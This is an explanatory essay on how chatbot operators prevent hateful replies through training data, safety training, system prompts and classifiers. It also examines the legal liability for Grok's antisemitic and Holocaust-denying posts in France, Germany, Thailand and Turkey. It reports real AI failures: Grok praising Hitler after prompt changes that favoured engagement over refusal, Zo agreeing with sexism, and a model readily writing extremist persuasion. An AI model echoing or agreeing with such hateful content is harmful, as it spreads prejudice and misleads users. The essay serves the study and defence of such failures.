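A language model composes its replies instead of retrieving ones that a botmaster wrote or a user taught it, so the operator cannot fix a bad reply by correcting a file or closing a user's account. The operator has to make bad replies unlikely beforehand or block them before the user sees them. The model's developer chooses the text it learns from and trains it further in how to answer. An operator who rents the model can usually change only the system prompt and the filters on users' messages and the model's replies.

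Suppose a man asks a general-purpose chatbot for a funny wedding toast about how people of his new sister-in-law's nationality, which he names, are all thieves. He may mean it affectionately, and the request contains no slur or swear word, but the toast would be discriminatory. Each layer of filtering handles the request differently.

### Choosing what the model reads

A model trained on thousands of jokes about thieving foreigners can easily write another, so a developer may try to remove such jokes before training. Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook's research laboratory measured how much this helps in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020). They trained small chatbots on Reddit conversations and had them answer other Reddit comments. When they trained on everything, a classifier flagged 15.9% of the replies as unsafe. Leaving out exchanges that contained a flagged remark removed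 30% of the text and lowered the figure to 5.8%. Leaving out everything by users who were often offensive removed 70% of the text but lowered the figure only to 11.1%, because many Reddit users who are usually civil are sometimes offensive.

A chatbot trained only on clean data never learns how to respond to an insult. Xu and colleagues note that their models often copied the user's words, so a model trained on polite conversation might repeat a user's offensive joke.

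Dinan and colleagues explain why clean data cannot be enough. It can reduce what they call the instigator effect, in which the chatbot is the first to say something offensive, as Tay did. It does much less about the yea-sayer effect, in which the chatbot agrees with a user's offensive remark, because the chatbot has to recognize such a remark to avoid agreeing with it. Microsoft's Zo, for example, replied "Heck women:(" when a tester told it that women exaggerate their problems at work.

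Clean data also does not prevent the impostor effect, which is bad advice in a dangerous situation. In one test, a person told Apple's assistant Siri about taking OxyContin, a strong opioid, and asked how many drinks would be all right that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the person concluded that it was safe to drink until then. Acting on that conclusion could have been fatal, but a filter for offensive language would not block the reply because setting an alarm is not offensive.

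Chatbots seem to pick up the tendency to agree with offensive comments from the human conversations they are trained on. For *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) paid workers to label 2,000 Reddit threads and found that human replies agreed with 42% of offensive comments but only 13% of inoffensive ones. They suspect that people who dislike an offensive comment mostly don't reply to it. The models DialoGPT and GPT-3 were also almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one.

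DialoGPT's developers had removed threads containing offensive phrases from its training data. It still gave 179 offensive replies in the 2,000 threads, but only about 3% of them contained profanity, compared with 66% of Reddit users' offensive replies. Baheti and colleagues then trained a model further to agree less with offensive comments. Their best version agreed with them 19% less often than the original and gave 29% fewer offensive replies.

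### Training the model to decline

A developer can also keep the offensive remarks in the training data and change the answers. Xu and colleagues replaced the reply with an offer to talk about something else wherever a classifier flagged an exchange. The model learned to change the subject the same way it learned ordinary conversation, so nobody had to run a classifier once it was in use. When a user said that women belong in the home, the original model answered, "They sure do," while the retrained model proposed talking about Piccadilly Circus.

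A chatbot of this kind might answer the request for a toast by suggesting a chat about paddleboarding. A current assistant, trained on rules like OpenAI's, should instead decline the part about thieves and offer to tease the couple about something else.

Training has an advantage over a separate filter because it comes with the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filter out, as Xu and colleagues point out. The effect of the training can still wear off if somebody trains the model again for another purpose, which Wei and colleagues suspect has happened on character platforms.

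Developers now train models to refuse hateful requests so thoroughly that simple tests no longer reveal much. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results for gpt-oss-120b, a chat model that anyone can download. On the company's older test of hateful and harassing requests, 99.6% of the model's replies were acceptable. On a newer test, which uses longer and less straightforward conversations, the figure was 89.5% for non-violent hate and 89.8% for threatening hate. OpenAI made the newer test difficult on purpose, so its results don't show how often the model fails in everyday use. But a long argument with a chatbot resembles the newer test more than the older one.

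### The system prompt

An operator who rents a model can add a line to the system prompt, such as "Never demean people for their nationality." For the toast, this line would reinforce what the model had already learned. A system prompt takes almost no effort to write and works immediately, but this also makes it easy to get wrong.

An experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that instructions can make a chatbot worse more easily than they can make it better. They trained a small model to respond to style labels, a crude forerunner of the system prompt, and tested it on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. With no style set, 62.2% of its replies were acceptable. The figure was about the same with the label "calm" (60.0%) but dropped to 21.1% with "hostile".

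### Grok in July 2025

On July 4, 2025, Elon Musk wrote that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), an update that weekend instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them, and to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that a separate code change late on Monday, July 7, restored some discarded instructions for Grok's replies on X. By Tuesday Grok was calling itself MechaHitler, after a video game character.

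One series of Grok's posts began after a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg called the children who died in a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists", according to PBS's *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. Grok commented on the surname with a phrase from an antisemitic meme, "every damn time", and when users asked what it meant, it answered with stereotypes about Jews. Elsewhere, a user asked which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem". Grok named Adolf Hitler and wrote that he would "handle it decisively". That evening, xAI stopped Grok from replying on X.

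xAI apologized on Saturday. Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that the faulty update was live for 16 hours, as long as Tay was. xAI blamed three of the revived instructions, which it had identified by experiment. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third was to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging".

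xAI said in a statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its "core values" and to follow the earlier posts in a thread, including any hate speech, when it should have refused. In effect, xAI had instructed Grok to agree with users. Under that prompt, the man's request for a toast about thieves would have been an invitation to match his tone.

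xAI deleted the revived instructions, reorganized the code and published the new system prompt. Its explanation fits what happened, since neo-Nazi accounts were among those egging Grok on, but it is incomplete. The line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI had removed on Tuesday, is not among the three it blamed. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, a similar permission remained in the prompt of the newer Grok 4. That is reasonable if xAI's experiments were right, but the public has only the company's word for them. Lines of this sort do have effects. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes tests in which that month's changes moved Grok to the right on more than half of the political questions.

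xAI also said that the fault lay in the prompt and not in the underlying model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior* reports. But none of the three instructions mentions Jews or Hitler. The model had to have learned the meme about surnames in training, or found it on X, before any prompt could bring it out. And a competent output filter would have stopped a post that recommended Hitler, whatever the prompt contained. On Tuesday night xAI announced that it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests that its earlier check was weak or missing.

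Even after the new prompt, Grok 4 answered "MechaHitler" when users asked for its surname. It has no surname, so it searched the internet and found the jokes about the previous week. According to Willison (2025), xAI then changed the prompt again, telling the model not to rely on what earlier versions of Grok had said. Neither change prevented Grok's false post about Auschwitz later that year or its racist posts of March 2026.

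### Checking the message and the reply

An input classifier may stop the man's message before it reaches the model. This saves the computation needed to generate a reply, but the operator doesn't find out what the model would have written, which might have been a kind toast. The same classifier might also stop the bride's message if she writes that her brother-in-law called her people thieves and asks how to answer him.

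An output classifier can allow the advice to the bride and a harmless toast while blocking a toast about thieves. Like a filter on Luda's replies, it must score the reply together with the conversation.

Xu and colleagues compared using a separate classifier with training the model itself to be safe. They paid people to goad chatbots into offensive replies, collected more than 5,700 conversations this way, and trained one version of the classifier on them. They tested each setup on 180 other provocative conversations and had three people judge every reply. They also counted how often each chatbot needlessly changed the subject in ordinary conversation.

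| Arrangement | Acceptable replies to provocation | Unacceptable replies out of 180 | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety trained into the model | 75.6% | 44 | 0.0% |
| Separate classifier | 87.2% | 23 | 2.6% |
| Separate classifier, trained on provocations | 94.4% | 10 | 0.3% |
| The same, plus a filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 6 | 4.8% |

Without any of these measures, only 55.0% of the replies were acceptable. The separate classifier did better than safety training, and training it on provocations improved it further while reducing needless changes of subject. The result somewhat overstates that version's performance, because its training conversations came from the same exercise as the test. Xu and colleagues also prevented the model from using words on a blocklist. A classifier still flagged 7.9% to 9.1% of its replies to Reddit comments, compared with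 10.0% without the blocklist, because the model expressed the same sentiments in inoffensive words.

The filter for sensitive topics, which covered politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sex, caught a few more bad replies but annoyed people. With only this filter, the chatbot changed the subject in 8.0% of its ordinary replies, and 63% of the people who compared it with the unfiltered chatbot preferred the unfiltered one. The other classifiers had no significant effect on how much people wanted to keep talking.

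### A million replies

Even a filter with low error rates makes many mistakes on a popular chatbot. A filter like the one in the earlier example catches 95% of offensive text and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. If a chatbot sends 1,000,000 replies and 0.5% of them (5,000) are offensive, the filter blocks 4,750 of those and misses 250. It also blocks 19,900 acceptable replies, so only about 19% of the replies it blocks are offensive.

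The operator can raise the score at which the filter blocks a reply. If the filter then catches 80% of the offensive replies and wrongly blocks 0.2% of the others, it blocks 4,000 offensive replies and 1,990 acceptable ones, and misses 1,000 offensive ones. About 67% of the blocked replies are now offensive, but four times as many offensive replies get through. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The operator of a children's tutoring chatbot might reasonably accept 19,900 needless refusals, but that many would make a research tool for historians of fascism unusable.

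The share of correct blocks also depends on how common offensive text is. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several models the written rules of the social network Bluesky and asked them to find harmful posts of every kind, from threats to pornography. In a random sample, where 2.7% of the posts were harmful, Google's Gemini 3.5 was right about 55% of the posts it flagged. With the same rules, it was right about 88% of those it flagged in a set of posts that Bluesky had already flagged, most of which were harmful.

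In the random sample of 1,000 posts, Bluesky's own system flagged no harmless posts but found only 12% of the harmful ones, compared with 67% for Gemini. Only 27 of the posts were harmful, so a few different classifications would change these percentages noticeably. No model flagged any of another 1,000 posts by news organizations, universities and similar bodies. The models easily classify plainly harmless text correctly, and their false positives come from text that resembles something harmful.

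### Classifiers that follow a written policy

The classifiers of 2020 learned what was offensive from labeled examples, so a company that changed its rules needed new labels. Many newer classifiers are language models that take written rules as input along with the text, so a company can change its filter by editing the rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two such models, which apply whatever policy a developer supplies.

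The wording of the policy matters a great deal. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) gives models two policies on hate speech. The permissive one removes only text that explicitly dehumanizes people for a trait such as race or religion, and allows slurs used without that intent. The strict one removes anything that someone could consider disrespectful and includes the instruction "When in doubt, remove." The toast would certainly fail under the strict policy. It might pass under the permissive one, because calling people thieves insults them without denying that they are human.

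Researchers usually report the precision and recall of such classifiers. Precision is the share of flagged texts that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking texts that the classifier flags. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high. The first filter in the example of a million replies has a recall of 95% but a precision of 19%, which gives an F1 score of about 32%.

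*CoPE* (2025) presents a small policy-following classifier that scored 91% on hate speech, compared with 87% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Based on the reported results, in a test with 1,000 hateful texts CoPE would catch 930 and wrongly flag about 115 acceptable texts, while GPT-4o would catch 780 and wrongly flag about 24. An operator worried about censoring users might well prefer GPT-4o despite its lower score.

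Results are weaker when the classifier has to make finer distinctions. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts text into hate speech, merely offensive speech and normal speech, using detailed guidelines that a language model worked out from examples. Its average F1 score was 68.35%, and its false-positive rate for hate was 16.79% in a test across groups of people. OpenAI gave its larger safeguard model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right about all of them. The model's answers were correct for 46.3% of the texts, and those of OpenAI's internal version for 52.2%.

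Two companies with similar rules may block quite different things if they use different moderation systems. Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes of the Annenberg School for Communication compared moderation systems on identical hate speech and found that some flagged text that others accepted. A model specialized for safety can also perform worse than a general one. In tests by Majumdar and colleagues, a model from Meta's Llama Guard series had an F1 score of 0.14 on random posts, while the general model it was built from had 0.44.

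OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform one that reasons from a policy. Reasoning is also slow. In tests by Majumdar and colleagues, the open model Gemma 4 checked about 49 posts a minute, including pictures, when it had to consider all of Bluesky's rules. At that rate, checking a million replies would take about two weeks.

OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only some of the text to the slow one. In the example above, the fast filter flags 24,650 replies, which would take the slow classifier a little over eight hours. If the slow classifier confirms 96% of the offensive replies it receives and wrongly confirms 5% of the acceptable ones, the system blocks 4,560 offensive replies and 995 acceptable ones, so about 82% of the blocked replies are offensive. This estimate is optimistic because the acceptable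 replies that reach the slow classifier are the ones that the fast filter wrongly flagged as offensive. The slow classifier also can't catch the 250 offensive replies that the fast filter missed.

OpenAI sometimes lets a slow classifier finish checking a reply after the user has received it, so that the user doesn't have to wait. The company can still step in if the classifier finds something unsafe, but by then the user may have copied the reply.

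### Dialects and reclaimed slurs

Filters make more mistakes with some people's language than with others'. Xu and colleagues cite 2019 research that found that common collections of labeled hate speech associate features of African American English with toxicity. A classifier trained on them can wrongly label the dialect as offensive. They also cite research that found that chatbots gave more offensive replies when the user wrote in African American English, so its speakers could be worse off whether or not the filter blocks their messages.

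Written policies were supposed to help by explaining what context to consider. Chance and Chang (2026) tested this in *Policy Over Purpose* with 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs, against Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the targeted group had judged each post, and by their judgments about 59% of the posts would be reclaimed uses if the author belonged to the group.

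Chance and Chang tested four general models and four moderation systems, measuring their agreement with the human judgments on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than random. Across all three slurs, scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the slur against Black people, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best reached 0.04. A program that called every post reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time, and only two systems did better, both with extra instructions.

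WildGuard, a system for checking conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. The test is slightly unfair, since WildGuard's developers meant it for requests, not posts. Several of the tested models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also old by now. But WildGuard makes the same mistake that wordfilter makes with "Pakistan", even though WildGuard is far more complicated.

Adding definitions to the prompt helped some models and made others worse. Google's ShieldGemma improved most, from an F1 score of 0.45 to 0.64, after Chance and Chang added to its prompt that reclaimed language doesn't violate the policy. However, it gave lower violation scores to both hateful and reclaimed uses, so it had mostly become more lenient. The models' explanations also began to repeat the wording of the definitions, even when the decisions were wrong, so a moderator could easily think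 the models had understood the definitions.

### Testing whole chatbots

A user meets all the layers at once, so some researchers test finished products. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that fights antisemitism, held more than 25,000 conversations with six models between August and October 2025. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) rates how well they recognized and rebutted antisemitic and extremist ideas. Swindle, in *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*, gives the scores out of 100:

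| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude | 80 |
| ChatGPT | 57 |
| DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini | 49 |
| Llama | 31 |
| Grok | 21 |

A model loses points if it fails to argue back, even if it expresses no prejudice itself, so the scores don't measure how often models give antisemitic replies. ADL also treats hostility to Zionism as a separate category, and people who draw the line between antisemitism and criticism of Israel differently will disagree with some of its judgments. All six companies have released newer models since.

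The models did best on survey questions and worst when ADL asked them to summarize documents. Some produced arguments for the theory that Jews control the financial system without indicating that the theory is false or harmful. OpenAI's rules allow its models to summarize hateful text that a user supplies, so a faithful summary of an antisemitic pamphlet can follow those rules and still fail ADL's test. One model also wrote a line about "Jewish-controlled central banks" for a YouTube presenter, which is much harder to defend because ADL had not supplied a pamphlet to summarize.

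Companies also differ in what their models will do on request. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to persuade people to do harmful things, such as join extremist causes. The latest GPT and Claude models almost always refused. Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost every request, without any attempt by the researchers to bypass its safeguards. Google has since replaced that model, but its release shows that a leading company can launch a model that refuses harmful requests much less often than its competitors' models do.

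Some prejudice shows up only across many replies. Jeffay (2026) reports in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* that Israeli researchers found popular chatbots tend to describe Jewish people as more privileged, more dominant and less warm than others. An output filter would be unlikely to block a single story about a rich and rather cold Jewish banker. The operator would have to compare hundreds of stories to notice that the Jewish characters are usually described that way.

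Safeguards also weaken outside English. In July 2026 ADL published a comparison of 800 replies from four chatbots in English and Persian, according to Кенер (2026) in *Чат-боты с ИИ не могут выявить антисемитизм на фарси*. The Jerusalem Post's *ADL* reports that the chatbots were "without exception" worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian.

Classifiers may also work less well in some languages than in others. OpenAI tested its larger safeguard model on general-knowledge questions in 14 languages. At its most thorough setting, the model answered 85.3% correctly in Spanish but only 60.2% in Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers. OpenAI notes that this test doesn't measure how well the model applies a policy. But a classifier that misunderstands ordinary questions in Yoruba is unlikely to do better with polite insults, and testing the filter only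 in English would not reveal the problem.

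## Statements that are crimes in some countries

A filter gives a sentence the same score wherever the reader lives, but the sentence may be legal in one country and a crime in another. Grok falsely claimed that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were used for disinfection against typhus. Knowingly publishing that claim is a crime in France and Germany. Britain has no specific law against Holocaust denial, and no criminal law in the United States applies to it. Laws against denial assume that a person is speaking and means something by it, which is easy to show for some chatbot replies and very hard for others.

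### What the statutes punish

The table lists some offences that a chatbot's reply could fit. The prison terms are the basic maximums, which some countries raise in aggravated cases.

| Country | Offence | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| France | Publicly contesting Nazi crimes against humanity | 1 year |
| France | Publicly inciting hatred, discrimination or violence | 1 year |
| Germany | Inciting hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group | 5 years |
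| Germany | Publicly approving, denying or playing down Nazi genocide | 5 years |
| England and Wales | Stirring up racial hatred | 7 years |
| Thailand | Defaming, insulting or threatening the king, queen, heir or regent | 15 years |
| Thailand | Defaming anyone in a publication | 2 years |
| Turkey | Insulting the president | 4 years |
| Turkey | Publicly insulting the memory of Atatürk, the republic's founder | 3 years |

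France has banned Holocaust denial since 1990, when parliament added the offence to the press law of 1881. Section 130 of Germany's Criminal Code covers both Holocaust denial and incitement.

A framework decision that the European Union adopted in 2008 requires its members to punish people who intentionally and publicly incite violence or hatred against others for their race, color, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. Members must also punish people who publicly condone, deny or grossly trivialize genocide in a way likely to incite such violence or hatred. The decision does not cover hatred of women or gay people, so Lee Luda's remark about lesbians falls outside the European minimum, although France and several other members have broader laws.

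The framework decision also requires each member state to be able to prosecute online speech at least when the offender acts from its territory or the material is on a server there. An American chatbot may meet neither condition, so a country that wants to prosecute over its output has to rely on broader rules of its own. French courts look for signs that a text from abroad is aimed at readers in France. Grok's post was in French and answered a French user.

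In England and Wales, the Public Order Act 1986 makes threatening, abusive or insulting words a crime if the speaker intends to stir up racial hatred or is likely to do so in the circumstances. The rule is narrower for religion and sexual orientation, where the words must be threatening and the speaker must intend to stir up hatred. A publisher who did not intend to stir up racial hatred has a defense if he proves that he did not know what the material said and had no reason to suspect it. An operator might use this defense for a reply that users taught the bot and nobody at the company had read, but it would be less convincing if the company had already received many complaints about the bot.

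Laws in Thailand and Turkey protect particular people as well as groups. Thailand sets a minimum of three years in prison for insulting the king, and each Facebook post can count as a separate offence. In January 2024 a Thai appeals court sentenced Mongkol Thirakot to 50 years for a series of posts.

American law permits nearly all of this, including denying the Holocaust, insulting a president and calling an entire nationality thieves. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader and held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Threats and a few other narrow kinds of speech also remain punishable.

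### A French charge of denial

Suppose someone in France asks a bot about the gas chambers and the bot replies with Grok's sentence. A prosecutor would have to show that the sentence contests a Nazi crime against humanity, that it reached the public, and that the accused is legally responsible for publishing it and acted intentionally.

The wording would probably be enough to count as Holocaust denial under French law. The Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, accepts that people can contest these crimes in a disguised form or by insinuation, without writing that the Holocaust never happened. A remark about typhus and ventilation is a familiar way of doing this.

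A post on X is plainly public, but a private chat is harder to classify. Under a French law of 2004, data that a service sends at one person's request counts as communication to the public unless it is private correspondence. That describes an ordinary web page, which a server sends to one visitor at a time but anyone can request. Scripted and taught replies work in much the same way. The botmaster, for example, writes a scripted reply for anyone who types the right question. A generated reply looks more like private correspondence because it is composed for one user in one conversation. An operator could therefore argue that a language model's reply was private even where a hand-written bot's identical reply was not. A court might equally reason that a service open to millions of people is public however it composes its replies.

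A 1982 French law on broadcasting, which also governs online services, sets the order in which people answer for a publication. The publication director, who is legally in charge of what a service publishes, comes first if the message existed in fixed form before the public received it. Otherwise the author comes first, followed by the producer if there is no author to prosecute. French courts use "producer" for the person who set up a service for people to exchange views on. The publication director is not liable for a message that a user posts in a space for user contributions if he did not know of it before it appeared and removed it promptly once he did.

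This scheme is easy to apply to a scripted reply. Because the text existed in advance, the operator's publication director is the principal offender and the botmaster who wrote it is an accomplice. The author of a taught reply is the user who typed it, and the director's liability depends on what he knew and how fast he acted.

A generated reply has no author in the ordinary sense. The software holds the finished text for an instant before posting it, so a court could call the text fixed and hold the director responsible, although nobody had a chance to read it. If the court decided the text was not fixed, it would look for an author, find none, and might then treat the operator as the producer. In both cases, responsibility would fall on a person at the company. Who that person is matters unusually because French law exempts companies themselves from criminal liability for press offences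 of this type.

French law requires intent for offences of this seriousness, and intent is the hardest element to prove for a generated reply. A botmaster who types the sentence and publishes it as his own answer has chosen the words, and so has a user who teaches it to a bot, but an operator who never saw it has not. Nobody chooses the words of a generated reply, so the prosecutor would have to prove something close to a choice, for example that someone instructed the model in a way he knew would produce denial, or read the post and decided to leave it up.

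### The German version

German law covers many of the same issues but treats some of them differently. Section 130 makes it a crime to approve of, deny or play down, publicly or at a meeting, an act of genocide committed under Nazi rule in a manner likely to disturb the public peace. Since a 2018 Federal Constitutional Court decision, judges can generally presume that denial is likely to disturb the peace, but they need specific evidence of this for playing down genocide. Grok's sentence denies the purpose of the gas chambers outright, so the presumption would help the prosecutor.

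A one-to-one chat is generally not public in this sense. But section 130 also forbids giving such material to anyone under 18, even in private. A denial that is not an offence when a bot sends it to an adult may therefore be an offence when the bot sends it to a 15-year-old, if somebody had the necessary intent.

Germany also requires intent, but a person has it if he recognizes that a result is possible and accepts it. Carelessness is not enough. A botmaster who writes a Holocaust denial is guilty under either country's rule, and so is a user who teaches one to a bot knowing that strangers will read it. The rules differ on an operator who has seen his bot deny the Holocaust, does nothing about it and keeps it posting. A German prosecutor could argue that he accepted the next denial. The operator would answer that he knew the model sometimes failed but hoped it would not fail again, and a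 court might need internal messages to tell which was true.

Germany has no special order of responsibility for press offences under the Criminal Code and holds responsible the person who committed the act. Companies cannot be held criminally liable, but the authorities can fine a company when a manager commits an offence or fails to supervise others properly.

A German court may also lack jurisdiction over the operator. In 2000 the Federal Court of Justice held that Germany could prosecute Fredrick Töben, an Australian who had published Holocaust denial on an Australian website. But in 2016, in a case about a speech in Switzerland, the same court decided that a risk to the public peace in Germany did not make an act committed abroad count as committed in Germany. Parliament later extended the law to online incitement from abroad, but only for offenders who are German or whose life is based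 in Germany, which excludes an American executive of an American chatbot company.

German law exempts material that serves education, art, research or reporting, so it would probably allow the history tutor to quote a Nazi leaflet for a pupil. The exemption would not cover Grok, which gave the lie as its own answer to a factual question.

### The French investigation of Grok and X

The Paris investigation of X began with two reports about the alleged use of X's algorithm for foreign interference, not about the Holocaust. Parquet de Paris (2025), the city's prosecution service, said its cybercrime unit received them on January 12, 2025, one from a member of parliament and the other from a senior official. In July the prosecutors handed the inquiry to the gendarmerie, one of France's two national police forces.

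X called the investigation politically motivated and said it had not complied with the authorities' demands. According to *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026), X said the demands included access to its recommendation algorithm and to real-time data about every user's posts. The company also accused the prosecutors of distorting French law to restrict free speech.

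Grok posted its sentence about Auschwitz on Monday, November 17, 2025. Scottish Legal News' *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot investigated for Holocaust denial* reports that the post appeared to confirm claims by a French neo-Nazi already convicted of Holocaust denial. Newsday reports that the Auschwitz Memorial objected on X that the reply distorted history and broke the platform's rules. The post stayed up for three days and drew more than a million views.

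On Wednesday the prosecutors told the news agency AFP that they had added the comments to their investigation and would analyze how the AI worked. The post was still visible that evening, according to Justice Info's *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. Two French organizations, the Human Rights League and SOS Racisme, said they would file complaints. The timing matters for intent because X might say that it didn't know about the post on Monday, but could hardly say so after prosecutors had announced a criminal inquiry into it.

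Grok later wrote that its reply had been wrong and was no longer online. Those corrections were also generated, so they are weak evidence of what anyone at xAI knew or thought. Scottish Legal News quotes xAI as saying that it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", but the company had announced this in July, after the MechaHitler posts. The statement therefore doesn't explain what xAI did about the Auschwitz post. If anything, it makes the post harder to excuse, because a notorious piece of Holocaust denial got past whatever check the company had added four months earlier.

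In January 2026 the investigation expanded again, after Grok had produced huge numbers of sexualized images of real people at users' request. On February 3 investigators searched X's Paris offices with Europol, the European Union's police agency, present. The French law firm DDG says the investigators were looking for data on content moderation, technical information on the ranking algorithms, material linked to Grok, and internal documents about how the company made decisions. The internal documents could show whether anyone discussed the Auschwitz post while it was still online.

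Parquet de Paris (2026) listed seven suspected offences that day, including contesting crimes against humanity. It summoned Elon Musk and Linda Yaccarino to voluntary interviews on April 20, describing them as the managers of X in fact and in law at the time of the events. That description suits an offence for which French law holds a particular person responsible. However, Yaccarino left X in July 2025, four months before the Auschwitz post, so it is hard to see how she could be held responsible for it. The prosecutors called their approach constructive and said they wanted X to comply with French law, since it operated in France.

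X called the search "staged" and the allegations "baseless", and said that it "categorically denies any wrongdoing". Musk called the search a "political attack". Corbet reports that the day before the search, Musk's space company SpaceX had announced that it was taking over xAI, which develops Grok.

The US Justice Department then refused to help French investigators, in a two-page letter reported by the Wall Street Journal and cited in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"* (Petrequin, 2026). The department called the case "politically charged" and accused France of trying to regulate a social media company through prosecution. It also said the First Amendment protected the company, according to Euronews (2026). Musk welcomed the refusal and wrote, "This needs to stop."

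The refusal is a serious obstacle because evidence of what xAI's engineers knew about Grok is presumably mostly in the United States, and without it the prosecutors may struggle to prove intent. Extradition would be harder still for the denial charge, because the treaty between the two countries covers only conduct that both of them punish. Both do punish the conduct alleged in the charges about images of children.

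Neither Musk nor Yaccarino came to Paris on April 20. *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* (Turki, 2026) reports that the prosecutors "noted the absence of those summoned" and said their work would continue. The interviews were voluntary, so staying away was not an offence.

On May 6 the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. In a second statement, Parquet de Paris (2026) listed nine suspected offences, adding two about personal data and one about the secrecy of correspondence. The judges can place a suspect under formal investigation if there is serious or consistent evidence that he probably took part in an offence. They can summon Musk to do this. If he stays away again, Vidalon notes, they can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing him under formal investigation.

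The prosecutors also changed the wording of the denial charge. In February they wrote only of contesting a crime against humanity. In May they added that "the artificial intelligence Grok" had facilitated it. *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France* (Davies, 2026) describes the suspicion as complicity in denial, but the prosecutors use "complicity" only for the images of children. Their wording for the denial charge treats Grok as a tool that helped somebody contest the Holocaust, without identifying who. It could be the neo-Nazi whose claims Grok confirmed, someone who ran the service, or both.

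The statement also does not specify which of the nine charges the prosecutors want to bring against which suspect. If the exemption for press offences applies, the three companies in the case could face the other charges but not the one for denying the Holocaust at Auschwitz. The case would still be large without that charge, which is among the least severely punished on the list. Denial can bring one year in prison, compared with ten for distributing sexual images of children as part of an organized group.

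In August 2026, unconfirmed reports circulated that French magistrates wanted to treat X as a joint author of its users' posts, which would remove its protection as a host and might lead to the network being blocked in France (Godard, 2026, *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X*). Later that month, Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime unit, drew attention with a book due out on September 2. In it she calls for Musk to be placed under formal investigation (Noude, 2026, *Elon Musk*), which suggests that the judges had not yet done so when she wrote it. Brousse had also led the investigation in which French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, in 2024.

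French prosecutors' choice of suspects shows that they don't think a machine's authorship rules out criminal responsibility. No court has yet agreed with them, and it is still unresolved, as it was in November 2025, who intended the sentence Grok wrote.

### Insulted rulers in Thailand and Turkey

In 2012, after users had taught the chatbot SimSimi to insult leading politicians, the Thai authorities warned that users who posted its libellous replies could face prosecution, whether or not they had written the replies themselves.

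Under Thai law, a person commits defamation by telling a third person something likely to damage somebody's reputation, and faces a longer sentence for publishing it. Someone who teaches SimSimi that a named minister takes bribes is arguably telling every stranger who asks. Someone who gets this answer and posts a screenshot on Facebook has published it. Saying that a chatbot wrote it is little help, just as it would be little help for someone who reprinted a libel from a newspaper to say that the newspaper wrote it.

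Users who posted screenshots were also the easiest people to reach, because they were in Thailand and had often posted under their own names. SimSimi's makers were in South Korea, and only they knew who had taught the bot a reply. Warning users about sharing screenshots may protect reputations, but it also frightens people who only wanted to show their friends how rude the bot had become.

On July 9, 2025, in the same week as the MechaHitler posts, a court in Ankara ordered some of Grok's posts blocked, and the city's chief prosecutor opened an investigation. Grok had given vulgar answers to questions in Turkish, and the authorities said some of them insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Atatürk and religious values. Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish expert on internet law, said the authorities had identified about 50 posts and called Turkey the first country to censor Grok. The government said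 it could ban the chatbot completely if necessary.

Turkey's court order avoided nearly every difficulty in the French case, because a judge who blocks a post to protect public order doesn't have to decide who wrote it or whether anyone meant it. Blocking is therefore much faster than prosecution, but it is also more open to abuse, since a court can block a post before anyone has defended it. Turkish prosecutors have also prosecuted journalists and schoolchildren for insulting the president, so what they treat as an insult can be ordinary political criticism.

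A court order that lists 50 posts is also a poor remedy for insults from a language model. Grok can answer the same question a minute later with a different insult at a new web address, and the court would have to issue another order to cover it.

### Blocking by country or applying the strictest law

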